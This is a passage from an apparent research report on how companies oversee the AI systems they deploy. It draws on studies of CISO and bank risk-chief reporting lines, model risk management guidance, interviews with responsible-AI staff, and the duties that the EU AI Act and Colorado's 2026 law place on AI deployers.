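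Many security professionals think it is a mistake for the chief information security officer (CISO) to report to the chief information officer. TechTarget's *Why the ideal CISO reporting structure is highest level* describes this as typically the least effective arrangement. It also links lower "security success" to CISOs whose superior does not report directly to the chief executive. "Security success" could mean something other than fewer breaches, such as a larger budget or a favorable opinion of the security team.

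There is little sound evidence that any reporting line reduces breaches. Varghese and Bui (2026), in *From Oversight to Resilience*, say there is limited evidence connecting a CISO's position to a company's ability to respond to security incidents. They are trying to add to it by using a language model to record where each CISO reports, how capable the CISO is, and how ready the company appears to be for an incident, based on the cybersecurity statements in US companies' annual reports. Companies write these statements about themselves, so it is important that the researchers also plan to compare them with what happened after actual breaches.

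*Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons* (Gao, 2023) compares CISOs who report inside and outside IT, but it measures operating income, which does not establish whether the companies were any safer. Companies with more security awareness had lower operating income, and the association was weaker where the CISO reported outside IT.

In another part of the dissertation, Gao found that among companies that had been breached, those that paid their technology executives more notified the SEC sooner, while those that paid other executives more notified it later. Cybersecurity experience on the board weakened the first effect and strengthened the second. A CISO with direct access to an expert board may therefore still have trouble getting a breach disclosed promptly.

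Gao also found that companies were more likely to put a CISO in top management if their industry peers had done so and had suffered breaches. Research on reporting lines would have to account for this, because companies under threat may promote their CISOs, just as companies exposed to bribery may promote their compliance chiefs.

Centralized IT governance may also help prevent breaches. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data* (2022), which applies the distinction between symbolic and substantive adoption to the hiring of security staff after a breach, describes centralized governance as critical to prevention, citing earlier research. That would support having one group set the rules for AI systems across a company, but it would not show which department the group should belong to.

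### Bank risk departments in the financial crisis

Banks provide better evidence on rank and reporting lines, because the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 hit nearly all of them at once. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 publicly listed US banking groups that together held 78% of the assets in the country's banking system. From the banks' public filings, they built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk department was. It combines six measures:

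- whether the bank had a chief risk officer responsible for the whole company
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the risk chief's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

The researchers used a statistical procedure to weight the measures, so they did not have to decide which was most important. Their main outcome was *tail risk*, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7% across banks and years.

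Ellul and Yerramilli also considered a rival hypothesis that closely resembles decoupling. Banks might appoint risk managers "merely to satisfy bank supervisors" while traders and executives keep the real power. If so, banks with stronger risk departments on paper would not have lower risk.

The results did not fit the rival hypothesis. Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during the crisis. The standard deviation of the index measures how much banks' scores typically differed, and an increase of one standard deviation was associated with 10.6% lower tail risk. The researchers also compared each bank with itself between 1995 and 2010, and found that the same increase was associated with a reduction in tail risk the following year equal to 13.2% of the average.

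It is less clear what the risk departments did to bring this about. Banks with strong departments appeared to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities that helped set off the crisis, but this link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled more fully for bank size. They also found no clear link between strong departments and the volume of derivatives trading. The index measures a risk chief's status, not how often the risk chief stopped a trade. Ellul and Yerramilli cite a study by Keys and colleagues (2009) that comes closer to actual decisions. It found that lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay had fewer defaults on the mortgages they issued.

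A cautious culture could explain both a powerful risk chief and low losses. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The banks with the greatest tail risk in that crisis had weaker risk departments over the next decade, and they did not strengthen them any more than other banks did. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of a culture that never changes, but not the effect of a sudden turn to caution, such as when a new chief executive sells risky assets and promotes the risk chief in the same year. Further statistical tests suggested that such changes were not the whole explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that the effect of a stronger risk department is very difficult to separate from the effect of a change in culture.

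Another kind of selection should make strong risk departments look less effective than they are, as may have happened with compliance chiefs and bribery. Banks with thinner capital and larger derivatives businesses tended to have stronger risk departments, presumably because they needed them. Strong departments were still associated with lower risk after the researchers adjusted for such differences, so this is some of the better evidence that an oversight department's standing matters.

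In 1994, 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer. By 2008 all of them did, so the title alone no longer distinguished one bank from another. But in 2009 the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives at only 43.5% of the banks. If AI governance develops in the same way, nearly every large company will eventually have a head of AI oversight, and that person's pay, access and power will be more informative than the title.

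### Risk chiefs who report to the board

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined whom the chief risk officer reported to. They recorded how 372 US banks were governed in 2006, then measured the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. The average bank's shares lost 38% of their value. About one bank in eight had its chief risk officer on the executive board, and this made almost no difference to the loss.

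Banks' returns seemed to depend heavily on whom the risk chief reported to. Among 85 mostly larger banks that disclosed enough detail, seven had a risk chief who reported to the board of directors and six had one who reported to the chief executive. After adjusting for size, capital and other differences, Aebi and colleagues estimated that returns were 24 to 33 percentage points better when the risk chief reported to the board, and 28 to 37 points worse when the risk chief reported to the chief executive, than at banks with neither arrangement. They think this is because chief executives want growth, and a risk chief who works for one has trouble insisting on restraint.

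These estimates come from only 13 banks, so one or two unusual cases could have strongly affected them. They also seem too large, because the average bank in the sample lost about 26%, and it is hard to believe that a reporting line alone made that much difference. A board that was already worried about risk might have both asked for direct reports and kept the bank out of dangerous investments. The researchers reduced the risk of confusing cause and effect by using governance data from before the crisis, since losses in 2008 cannot have caused a reporting line in 2006. But they found no valid way to separate the effect of reporting lines from that of other differences between banks.

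Aebi and colleagues also found that banks with a risk committee did worse than banks without one, unless the committee met often. Their estimates imply that a committee had to meet at least six or seven times a year for its bank to do as well as one with no committee, and the average was about four. Only about 20 banks had a committee, so the exact threshold means little, but the pattern fits the idea that a committee can exist mainly for show.

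Board independence did not protect the banks either, and in some of the analyses, banks with more independent directors, or more directors from finance, had lower returns during the crisis. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed their banks to take risks that shareholders liked at the time. If so, reporting to the board protects a risk chief only as much as the board chooses. The researchers also warn that a powerful risk chief may reduce profits in good years, which helps explain why a bank might not want one.

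For a company that uses AI, the two bank studies support giving the person in charge of AI safety high rank and a way to bypass executives who profit from taking risks. The studies provide less guidance on which department that person should lead, because they compared the power of risk chiefs who all had roughly the same job.

### How banks check their models

A bank may use hundreds of mathematical models to approve loans, set prices and estimate losses. Checking these models for errors and misuse, called *model risk management*, is the closest established equivalent to checking an AI system's behavior, because the people responsible compare a model's predictions with what happened.

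In the United States, SR 11-7 set out this practice from 2011 until April 17, 2026, when the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the core of the 2011 framework but is less prescriptive, according to the *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, a summary by the consulting firm Management Solutions. The table shows four of the main practices, with an example from lending and a possible equivalent for the clinic's AI telephone assistant.

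| Practice | A model that predicts loan defaults | The clinic's telephone assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The bank lists the model, its purpose and its known weaknesses | The clinic lists the assistant, its provider, its version and the calls it may handle |
| Independent validation | Specialists who did not build the model test its assumptions and predictions, usually before first use | Someone outside the team that runs the assistant makes test calls before launch and after updates |
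| Outcome monitoring | Analysts compare predicted defaults with actual ones | A nurse checks what happened to callers who mentioned chest pain |
| Effective challenge | Experts can force the bank to change the model or stop using it | The reviewer can have the assistant corrected or switched off |

Suppose a model predicts that 2% of a group of borrowers will default, and 4% do. The bank's analysts look for the cause, which may be an assumption that house prices would keep rising. The bank can then recalibrate the model, rebuild it, or correct its results manually. This process has behavioral tracking because people who can act on a change in the model's accuracy learn about it, even if nobody has edited the model's documents.

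Effective challenge requires skill, independence and authority together. A validator who lacks only authority may write an excellent report that the lending department ignores. An internal auditor might have independence and authority but lack the skill to judge whether the model's assumptions make sense.

The regulators write that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, "rather than on organizational structure". This suggests that which department houses AI oversight matters less than whether the reviewers meet the three requirements. But structure still matters somewhat to the regulators, who warn of conflicts of interest between reporting lines, such as those of the people who build a model and the people who validate it.

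The guidance on purchased models is especially relevant to companies that deploy AI. Under the guidance, even if a vendor refuses to reveal its code, data or methods, the bank should learn what it can about how the model works, have someone validate it, and keep checking whether its results remain accurate. A clinic that rents a language model likewise cannot inspect the model but can test its answers to the questions patients ask.

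It is uncertain how much model risk management reduces losses. The regulators base their advice on industry comments and 15 years of supervision. Neither crisis study measured how well banks validated their models, and the crisis came before SR 11-7. A bank can also turn validation into paperwork, for instance by filing a yearly report on each model without asking why the model's predictions failed.

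### Generative AI under the 2026 guidance

The new guidance does not cover AI agents or generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The regulators describe both as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers simpler AI models, so it applies to a conventional model that scores loan applications but not to a chatbot that discusses those applications with customers. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they may act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

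Banks still have to manage the risks of generative AI. The guidance tells them to choose suitable controls through their ordinary risk management, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the general expectations for banks still apply. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says bankers will have to work out many of the details themselves, particularly for AI agents. As of July 2026, the regulators planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI but had not yet done so, according to the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), which also says that countries' approaches are increasingly diverging.

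The old methods fit generative AI poorly, partly because the guidance defines a model as a method that turns data into "quantitative estimates". Analysts can compare an estimated default rate with the real one. But a chatbot may give thousands of different answers in a day, and someone has to decide what counts as a good answer before anyone can measure its error rate. Silent updates make this harder, because a yearly review could miss most of the time the chatbot was faulty.

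The guidance also defines model risk in terms of financial harm. A bank loses money when its model is wrong about borrowers, so it has its own reasons to correct the model. But when an AI system gives a customer bad advice, the harm may fall entirely on the customer. A company that copied the banks' definition could conclude that a harmful system posed little risk.

### Counting AI errors

Many AI errors leave no record that anyone would recognize as an error. A bank finds out when a borrower stops paying, and US law requires hospitals to report many data breaches. But if a clinic's AI assistant wrongly reassures a caller with chest pain, the caller might recover at home or go to a different hospital. The clinic would have a transcript of an apparently normal call, and no one would report an incident.

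This difference is one of degree, since many data breaches also go undiscovered, and a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans. Still, researchers could study hospitals and banks because others had already compiled breach lists and share prices. Most AI systems in companies have no such public record, so it would be difficult to repeat these studies for them.

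A deployer can produce its own figures by checking a random sample of answers or by sending the system test cases with known answers. If the clinic's assistant mishandles one in ten callers with chest pain, a random sample of 30 such calls has a 96% chance of including at least one mistake. If it mishandles one in a hundred, the clinic needs about 300 such calls for a 95% chance. Recognizing a mistake in the transcript may require a nurse. For rare but dangerous failures, a random sample would have to be impractically large, so staged calls that imitate the most worrying situations are a better use of the reviewer's time.

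Checking tends to raise the number of known errors, so an executive who judges the overseers by that number could punish them for doing their job. The error rate on a fixed set of test cases is a fairer measure of whether the system is getting worse, because it does not depend on how hard anyone looks for complaints.

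## Interviews and observation of people who carry out oversight

Researchers have interviewed employees and, less often, watched them work to learn how overseers spend their days, whom they talk to, and why no one acts on some warnings. Breach records and share prices contain little information about these things. Most of this research took place at companies that build AI products, so for a company that only uses AI, it is mainly evidence of what oversight jobs tend to be like.

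### What 161 studies can establish

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of "responsible AI", the usual industry name for work on the fairness, transparency, privacy and safety of AI systems. The studies appeared between 2019 and August 2025, and in each, researchers dealt directly with people working in industry.

The work has become more formal over those years. In the early studies, the few employees who tested whether a system treated some groups worse than others mostly improvised, and some teams looked for bias only after outsiders complained. Since 2023, researchers have more often found established testing procedures, steering committees and specialized jobs, such as responsible AI engineer or policy analyst. Early studies often found no documentation, while some recent ones found that employees' performance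 targets include documentation.

Deng and colleagues warn that these structures can turn into "symbolic compliance", another name for ceremonial compliance. They compare this with Edelman's account of personnel departments and suggest that it may already be happening in AI. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI work. A few studies looked at finance, human resources and health care, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply. Companies there often listed fairness testing as a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. This policy–practice decoupling suggests that nobody outside the companies was checking whether the tests took place.

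The methods limit what can be concluded. Researchers interviewed people in 106 of the studies, with 27 participants on average. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people work and asks about it, and only two included a controlled experiment. Interviews are a good way to learn why employees think a review is useless, but a frustrated employee may exaggerate, and a governance officer may praise a process that colleagues ignore. Neither can reliably say how the AI system behaved. The growth in formal roles may also partly reflect how researchers recruit participants, because people are easier to find once companies give them job titles that include "responsible AI".

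Deng and colleagues point out that researchers have studied engineers, responsible AI specialists and designers more than compliance officers, lawyers and purchasing staff. Most of the studies also concern older kinds of AI rather than generative AI. So the employees most likely to oversee a rented chatbot are among those researchers know least about.

### Distance from the people who run the system

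Few researchers have watched oversight take place, but Nahar, Yang and colleagues did so for *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025). During 2023 they spent about 22 hours in meetings at a technology organization, attending three meetings of its AI governance team, eight of project teams, and four sessions in which a governance team member worked with a data scientist. They also interviewed two members of the governance team and three data scientists.

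The governance team made a sincere effort. It wrote templates and training materials, coached colleagues, followed their progress and brought in outside researchers. Yet responsible AI came up only once, in passing, in the project meetings the team attended. One data scientist filled in the part of a design template about data sources because it helped with her immediate task, and skipped the parts on fairness and validation. Another team completed its assessment after the fact, solely to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist what concerns a project might raise, the data scientist immediately said there were none.

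A client who received that late assessment could not have told it apart from one that had shaped the project. But the gap looks more like confusion than deception, since the governance team wanted people to use the templates and the data scientists didn't see how the templates applied to them. Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage had taught staff to associate AI harm with race and gender, so the staff saw no risk in a project that involved neither. The researchers studied one organization and saw only meetings and working sessions, so they may have missed engineers discussing the same risks at their desks without calling them responsible AI.

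The researchers then tested a way to make the subject feel relevant. They asked 29 practitioners to identify possible harms from an AI system of their own. Some read invented stories in which that system caused severe and surprising harm. In one such story, a maintenance system neglects the elevator that a disabled employee needs because hardly anyone else rides it. Readers of these stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read plainer examples, and added five times as many new categories of harm. This is encouraging because the stories are easy to produce. The result shows that people can fill in a form more thoughtfully, but not that they went on to change their systems.

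Even in a small company, the people who build an AI product may be unfamiliar with the rules that govern it. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a startup with about ten people in development and related roles, which sold AI software for training and supporting industrial workers. Jarvers was its AI governance officer. The company held a certificate for ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages AI. Yet the paper reports that, before the study, AI governance there existed mainly in the officer's head and in documents that colleagues rarely read.

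In November 2025, Jarvers and an outside facilitator held a 90-minute workshop with eight of the staff, mostly engineers and developers. The group considered 14 requirements drawn from the EU AI Act, most of which the company did not yet have to meet, and charted each by its benefit and the effort it would take. They rated logging highly because customers' descriptions of errors were often incomplete, and a record of each step the AI took would let engineers see what had gone wrong. The company then installed a logging tool that served both compliance and debugging. The group rated technical documentation and formal risk management as high in effort and low in benefit.

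Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that developers take a rule seriously if they think it helps users or themselves, and treat it as a formality if it seems to help only auditors. The evidence is thin because the study had eight participants and the colleague in charge of governance collected their opinions. Seven of the eight still agreed afterward that governance competed with product improvements for time and money. Developers can also misjudge what is useful. Documentation may be of little use to the engineer who built a system but very useful to whoever has to investigate it after that engineer leaves. The logging tool still improves behavioral tracking, as long as someone reads the logs.

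*An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reports on a year-long assessment of a multinational with more than 50 largely independent business units. The researchers came from Stanford University and the luxury goods group LVMH. The multinational's head office had issued a charter of AI principles but had not finished building a way to check whether the units complied. Each unit interpreted the charter for itself, and the charter's influence depended heavily on personal relationships and on whether someone in the unit was enthusiastic about it. The group often had no single route for raising concerns about a high-risk project, and a unit might deal with an incident after launch without telling the rest of the group.

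The assessors relied on interviews, written answers and documents, and had no direct access to the systems' data or code. They acknowledge that their findings are not a judgment on how well the systems performed. If specialists could not make that judgment with a year and the company's cooperation, a head office that receives the same material each quarter is unlikely to be able to make it either.

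### No power to stop a launch

An overseer who finds a problem may be unable to do anything about it. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mainly with current or former AI ethics staff at technology companies, and about 40 hours spent at industry talks and workshops in 2022. The study is partly out of date because companies have since created many more formal roles, but it explains what happens to people who have such a role without authority.

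Colleagues were generally friendly to the ethics staff, but difficulties arose when a recommendation threatened to delay a product. The staff could not require changes, so they had to rely on persuasion and on managers who happened to sympathize. One staff member avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help the team build a better product. Others identified the most influential person on a team and made sure that person attended when they presented their results. These tactics sometimes succeeded, so whether a company fixed a fault could depend on personal relationships.

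Other features of the companies made persuasion harder. Teams had targets for revenue or user numbers, and nobody could easily quantify a harm that had not happened. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the relationships the ethics staff depended on. One intern had three bosses in three months. Another interviewee had started his company's AI ethics work but left because he expected to have to tell senior people to halt a launch, with nothing to protect him if they objected.

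Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director who had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. However, academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the business for racially biased algorithms. His reasoning is close to what Meyer and Rowan called the logic of confidence. He took the absence of reported problems as a sign of good management, so he saw no reason to ask the people whose job was to look for them.

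The researchers contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined, often because of confidentiality agreements. Those who agreed may have been unusually unhappy with their employers. But the employees with the most serious complaints may have declined on their lawyers' advice.

The ethics staff thought that the real power lay with product managers, who set a product's priorities and decide how its team spends time and money. To check this, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. The product managers tended to see themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards set by their superiors, and did not think it was up to them to decide whether a product was ethical enough to release. Some, usually at larger companies,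 assumed that another team had dealt with it. One said he trusted his colleagues to have approved the AI tool already, because so many teams reviewed a product before it went to market.

Ethics staff therefore expected product managers to take responsibility, and product managers expected executives or specialists such as the ethics staff to take it. Minard and Mellendorf described the same gap based on remarks at a webinar, but these interviews are better evidence of it. Minard and Mellendorf recommend naming in advance who can stop a system. This will help only if everyone who works on the system knows who that person is, and if that person can stop it without damaging their career.

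In the survey, 77% of respondents said that a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like was a challenge in using generative AI responsibly. This supports the prediction that much of the gap between AI policy and practice will be unplanned, although people who were knowingly faking compliance would be unlikely to tell a researcher. Respondents also reported what they had done:

| Practice with generative AI | Share of respondents |
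|---|---|
| Considered and protected data privacy | 47% |
| Took training in responsible AI | 43% |
| Asked about the data or model to learn its limits | 38% |
| Tested for fairness or bias | 30% |
| Audited the AI tools | 25% |
| Took none of the listed actions | 20% |
| Deliberately tried to make the system misbehave | 14% |

Privacy precautions and training can be worthwhile, but neither would reveal that a system had started giving dangerous answers. Testing that tries to provoke such answers was the most direct way to find them, and it was the rarest practice. It was much more common among respondents whose company had a policy on generative AI. Smith and colleagues describe it as about 14 times more likely in that group, but their figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in probability. For example, if 4% of respondents at companies without a policy did such testing,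 an odds ratio of 14 would mean that about 37% of those at companies with a policy did, which is roughly nine times the share.

That would still be a large difference, and it supports the case for written policies. But the same respondents described both the policy and the testing, and a company worried about its AI might well introduce both. Only about half of the survey respondents said they were product managers. Google funded the research, though the views are the researchers' own.

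### Rewards for finished paperwork

Employees also respond to what the company rewards. One product manager told Smith and colleagues that promotions depended heavily on releasing products, so a review that blocked a release without guidance on how to proceed also blocked the promotion. An employee in that position has much more reason to want the review finished than to want it to find problems.

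McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, found a similar incentive in compliance work. They interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and Britain, in jobs ranging from cybersecurity and data analysis to marketing and customer support. All worked for organizations that used AI in their core business processes, so the study is closer than most to a deployer's situation.

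Participants described compliance teams that were cut off from daily operations and had limited ability to enforce anything. Some departments did not want to be responsible for AI compliance. They saw its documentation as an administrative distraction from their real work and thought another department should keep them compliant. Surveys of which department leads AI governance cannot detect this reluctance, because they count a department as the leader whether or not it wanted the job.

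According to participants, company bonuses often depended on goals such as obtaining a compliance certificate. This gave employees a financial reason to assess their own systems generously, and the company paid the outside auditor who checked them. In some cases, the auditor discussed concerns with the company before writing the official report, which gave the company a chance to respond before there was any formal record. Participants said the process was more about maintaining documents than about whether they were any good.

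These allegations are serious, but they come from a small group that the researchers recruited through their own professional contacts. Only two of the 15 mentioned financial pressure on auditors, and the certificates they had experience with included older ones for information security. The mechanism is still plausible, and it would produce means–ends decoupling even if nobody lied. Staff would carry out every step of the certification process, and the bonus would be paid whether or not the AI system had improved.

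Changing what employees are rewarded for might help. Deng and colleagues report that some employees kept up the laborious work of documenting model evaluations once it counted toward their performance targets. Such a target could still encourage empty reports if managers only counted the reports. The clinic with the AI telephone assistant could set a target that is harder to meet with paperwork. It could stage a few calls each month in which a caller mentions chest pain, and reward its overseers for how quickly they notice any that the assistant mishandles.

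### Influential privacy officers, unchanged products

Corporate privacy departments faced an earlier version of this problem, and researchers disagree about how well they handled it. *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011) draws on interviews with chief privacy officers at American companies. Bamberger and Mulligan largely accepted critics' long-standing view that US privacy law was weak and confusing as written, but objected that nobody since 1994 had made a sustained study of how companies managed privacy in practice. They found influential officers who pressed their companies to take consumers' privacy seriously and to consider it when designing new technology.

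In *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2017) studied the engineers and other technologists who design the products and found that privacy officers' commitment had not spread to them. Waldman argues that a privacy officer can set policy at the top of a company but cannot alone make it part of everyone's routine. Deng and colleagues cite Waldman's later work as evidence that privacy compliance can fall into the pattern Edelman described.

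Both accounts can be accurate because they describe different parts of a company. An officer may persuade the chief executive, write a sound policy and truthfully report having influence, while an engineer several levels down never hears about the policy. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed officers whom their peers had identified as leaders in the field, so their study is good evidence of what a privacy officer can achieve but not of what a typical one does.

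Engineers can also give an incomplete account. If a privacy officer persuaded executives to drop a plan to collect customers' locations, the engineers who later built the product might never know that anyone had intervened. Bamberger and Mulligan later studied five countries, and this time their interviews included engineers, lawyers, campaigners and regulators. They still stressed the importance of the privacy professional, according to IAPP's *Bamberger, Mulligan talk 'Privacy on the Ground'*, although Mulligan was speaking to privacy professionals at the time.

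When a company puts its privacy office in charge of AI, interviewers can check whether the office affects the AI system by asking the people who configure it what they have done differently because of the office. They might mention a feature they removed or a release they delayed. If they remember only filling out a form, the office may have no effect on the system, even if the board respects it.

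### Coordinators who work close to the hazard

Laboratory safety is a more hopeful case. *Governing the gap* (Huising and Silbey, 2011) is based on six years of ethnography, or long-term observation, of a new system for managing environmental, health and safety rules in research laboratories. Under such a system, an organization writes its own procedures for meeting the law and monitors itself. The system's designers hoped to close the gap between rules and practice, but it kept reappearing because no set of procedures could anticipate everything that happens in a laboratory.

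Some front-line managers nevertheless kept the work reasonably close to the rules. Huising and Silbey identify four things they did:

- They talked openly about where practice differed from the rules.
- They asked questions without confining themselves to their own official duties.
- They put together the differing accounts of the people involved.
- They worked out practical compromises.

Huising and Silbey credit these managers' understanding of how people in the organization depended on one another, rather than the management system itself. The clinic could use a coordinator like this. By spending time with the nurses, the coordinator might hear that some callers say their chest feels "tight" and that the assistant doesn't treat this as chest pain. A policy that mentions only "chest pain" would not prompt anyone to look for this problem. The coordinator could ask an engineer to change the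 instructions that afternoon and the nurses to watch for similar calls.

Such a coordinator does not need everyone to share the same view of safety. In *Why do laws need to be practical?*, Silbey compared a biology department and a chemistry department with similar hazards. Both eventually complied with the law, although the chemists saw safety as part of their science and the biologists saw it as part of the setting they worked in. Silbey attributes their compliance to safety administrators who adapted their approach to each department. Engineers and nurses at the clinic might likewise have different reasons for reporting the assistant's mistakes.

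A coordinator can be close to the work without having power over it. A later article, *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance* (Huising and Silbey, 2013), describes safety managers who struggled to get their organization to respond when laboratories broke the rules. Professors were largely shielded from the consequences. A company's most profitable sales team could be similarly protected if its AI system misled customers. A coordinator who depends on good relationships may also accept a series of small compromises until practice is far from what the rule requires.

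Experts can use the same flexibility for their own purposes. *Co-opting regulation* draws on seventeen months of observation in a bioscience laboratory. It describes how scientists used their own judgment to combine safety rules with their expert practices, which helps explain why compliance varied. Some of their departures from the written rules may have made the laboratory safer, but an outsider would find it hard to tell which ones did.

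There is also little empirical evidence on whether the inspections and self-monitoring now common in laboratories work, as Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey (2023) note in *Rank Has Its Privileges*. Following the rules closely protects people only if the rules address the right hazards. A laboratory coordinator can spot an unlabeled bottle by walking past it, whereas the clinic's coordinator would have to open the transcripts or listen to the calls to find a problem.

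## What AI laws require and what inspections have found

A law can require a company that uses AI to produce a document, carry out a process or achieve a result. If the clinic with the AI telephone assistant only has to tell patients that a machine answers their calls, a notice is enough. If it has to monitor the calls, someone must do that work continually. If a law required that 99% of callers with chest pain reach a nurse, the clinic would break it when the assistant transferred too few of them, even if the clinic's paperwork was complete. Recent AI laws mostly require documents and processes. Duties to achieve results come mainly from older laws, such as those against discrimination, which apply whether a person or a computer made the decision.

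### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties for deployers concern "high-risk" systems. These include many systems that companies use for hiring, lending and education, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists what deployers of these systems must do. Some of the duties call for records or notices. The deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, tell employees before using the system in their workplace, and inform people when the system helps make certain decisions about them.

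Other duties require the deployer to follow a process. It must follow the provider's instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and stop using the system. It must also report serious incidents immediately. These include a death or serious harm to a person's health, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended law.

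A deployer that did all this well would have behavioral tracking, because someone would notice a dangerous change and act on it. But a deployer could also comply without noticing much. It has to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the provider strongly influences what it looks for. If the instructions told the clinic to check how many calls the assistant completed, the clinic could do so every week and never learn about the callers the assistant wrongly reassured. The deployer's duty to stop using a system also depends on having a reason for concern, and it will find fewer reasons if it monitors the system less closely.

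The Act treats financial institutions as having met the monitoring duty if they comply with EU financial rules on internal governance. This avoids duplication and may work well where those rules already require a bank to check its models. Where they do not, a bank could meet the duty by having a sound governance structure, without evidence of what a particular AI system does.

Article 26 requires a deployer that controls the input data to ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. This is the closest the article comes to requiring a result. It sets no maximum error rate for the system's output.

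None of these duties applies yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the duties now start on December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until the duties apply, inspectors cannot produce evidence on how well deployers carry them out.

### Colorado's narrower law

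Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law drops the original's requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programs (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*). Companies that wrote such assessments to satisfy the first law can now stop. Whether they do would be a fair test of how useful they found the assessments.

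The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and insurance. The deployer must give notice that it uses the technology. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the technology's role within 30 days. It must also keep records for three years to show that it complied.

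A person who receives an unfavorable decision can then ask for a human review, which the deployer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the relevant evidence, and must not default to the system's output. But each review covers one person's case and begins only if that person asks. A lender whose system had started rejecting qualified applicants far more often could send each of them an accurate notice without ever checking the overall rejection rate.

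The law requires a developer to notify deployers of any update that it knows, or should know, is likely to materially affect the system's outputs. This applies only if the developer sold, configured or advertised the system for the decisions the law covers. A company that adapts a general-purpose model to screen tenants may therefore get no notice from the model's provider.

The law would hardly apply to the clinic's telephone assistant. It excludes customer service triage and exempts most health care providers from its main duties, except in matters such as hiring and financial assistance. The clinic would still have to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, but that notice would remain accurate even if the assistant stopped transferring callers with chest pain.

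The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but enforcement may start later. LawFuel reported in June 2026 that a court order suspending enforcement, issued in a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI, also covers the new law. The suspension lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI will not file that request until the state has finished its rules. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was still suspended in early October. The attorney general held a hearing on draft rules on October 26. On November 20, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still advised companies to prepare for January 1.

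Enforcement looks likely to be light even after the suspension ends. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one full-time employee's time. Until 2030, most companies will get 60 days to correct a violation if the attorney general thinks they can correct it. The attorney general has also said that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding and that the phrase is undefined. The Chamber has an interest in stressing the uncertainty because it wants at least a year's delay, but companies would indeed have trouble telling what the phrase covers.

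### Voluntary frameworks

Two voluntary frameworks, both from 2023, address some of what the laws leave out. One is the ISO/IEC 42001 standard. The startup in Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos's study was certified under it, even though colleagues rarely read the startup's governance documents. To earn the certificate, a company needs an AI policy, risk and impact assessments, monitoring, internal audits and regular management reviews. The company sets its own objectives and chooses controls according to its risks. The certificate therefore covers the management system and does not establish that any particular AI system gives safe answers.

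The *AI Risk Management Framework*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is more of a guide. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Some of its recommendations directly concern behavior, such as monitoring how AI systems behave once they are in use and assigning responsibility for switching off a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. But NIST issues no certificate, and a company can say it follows the framework without anyone checking.

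### Who has to be responsible

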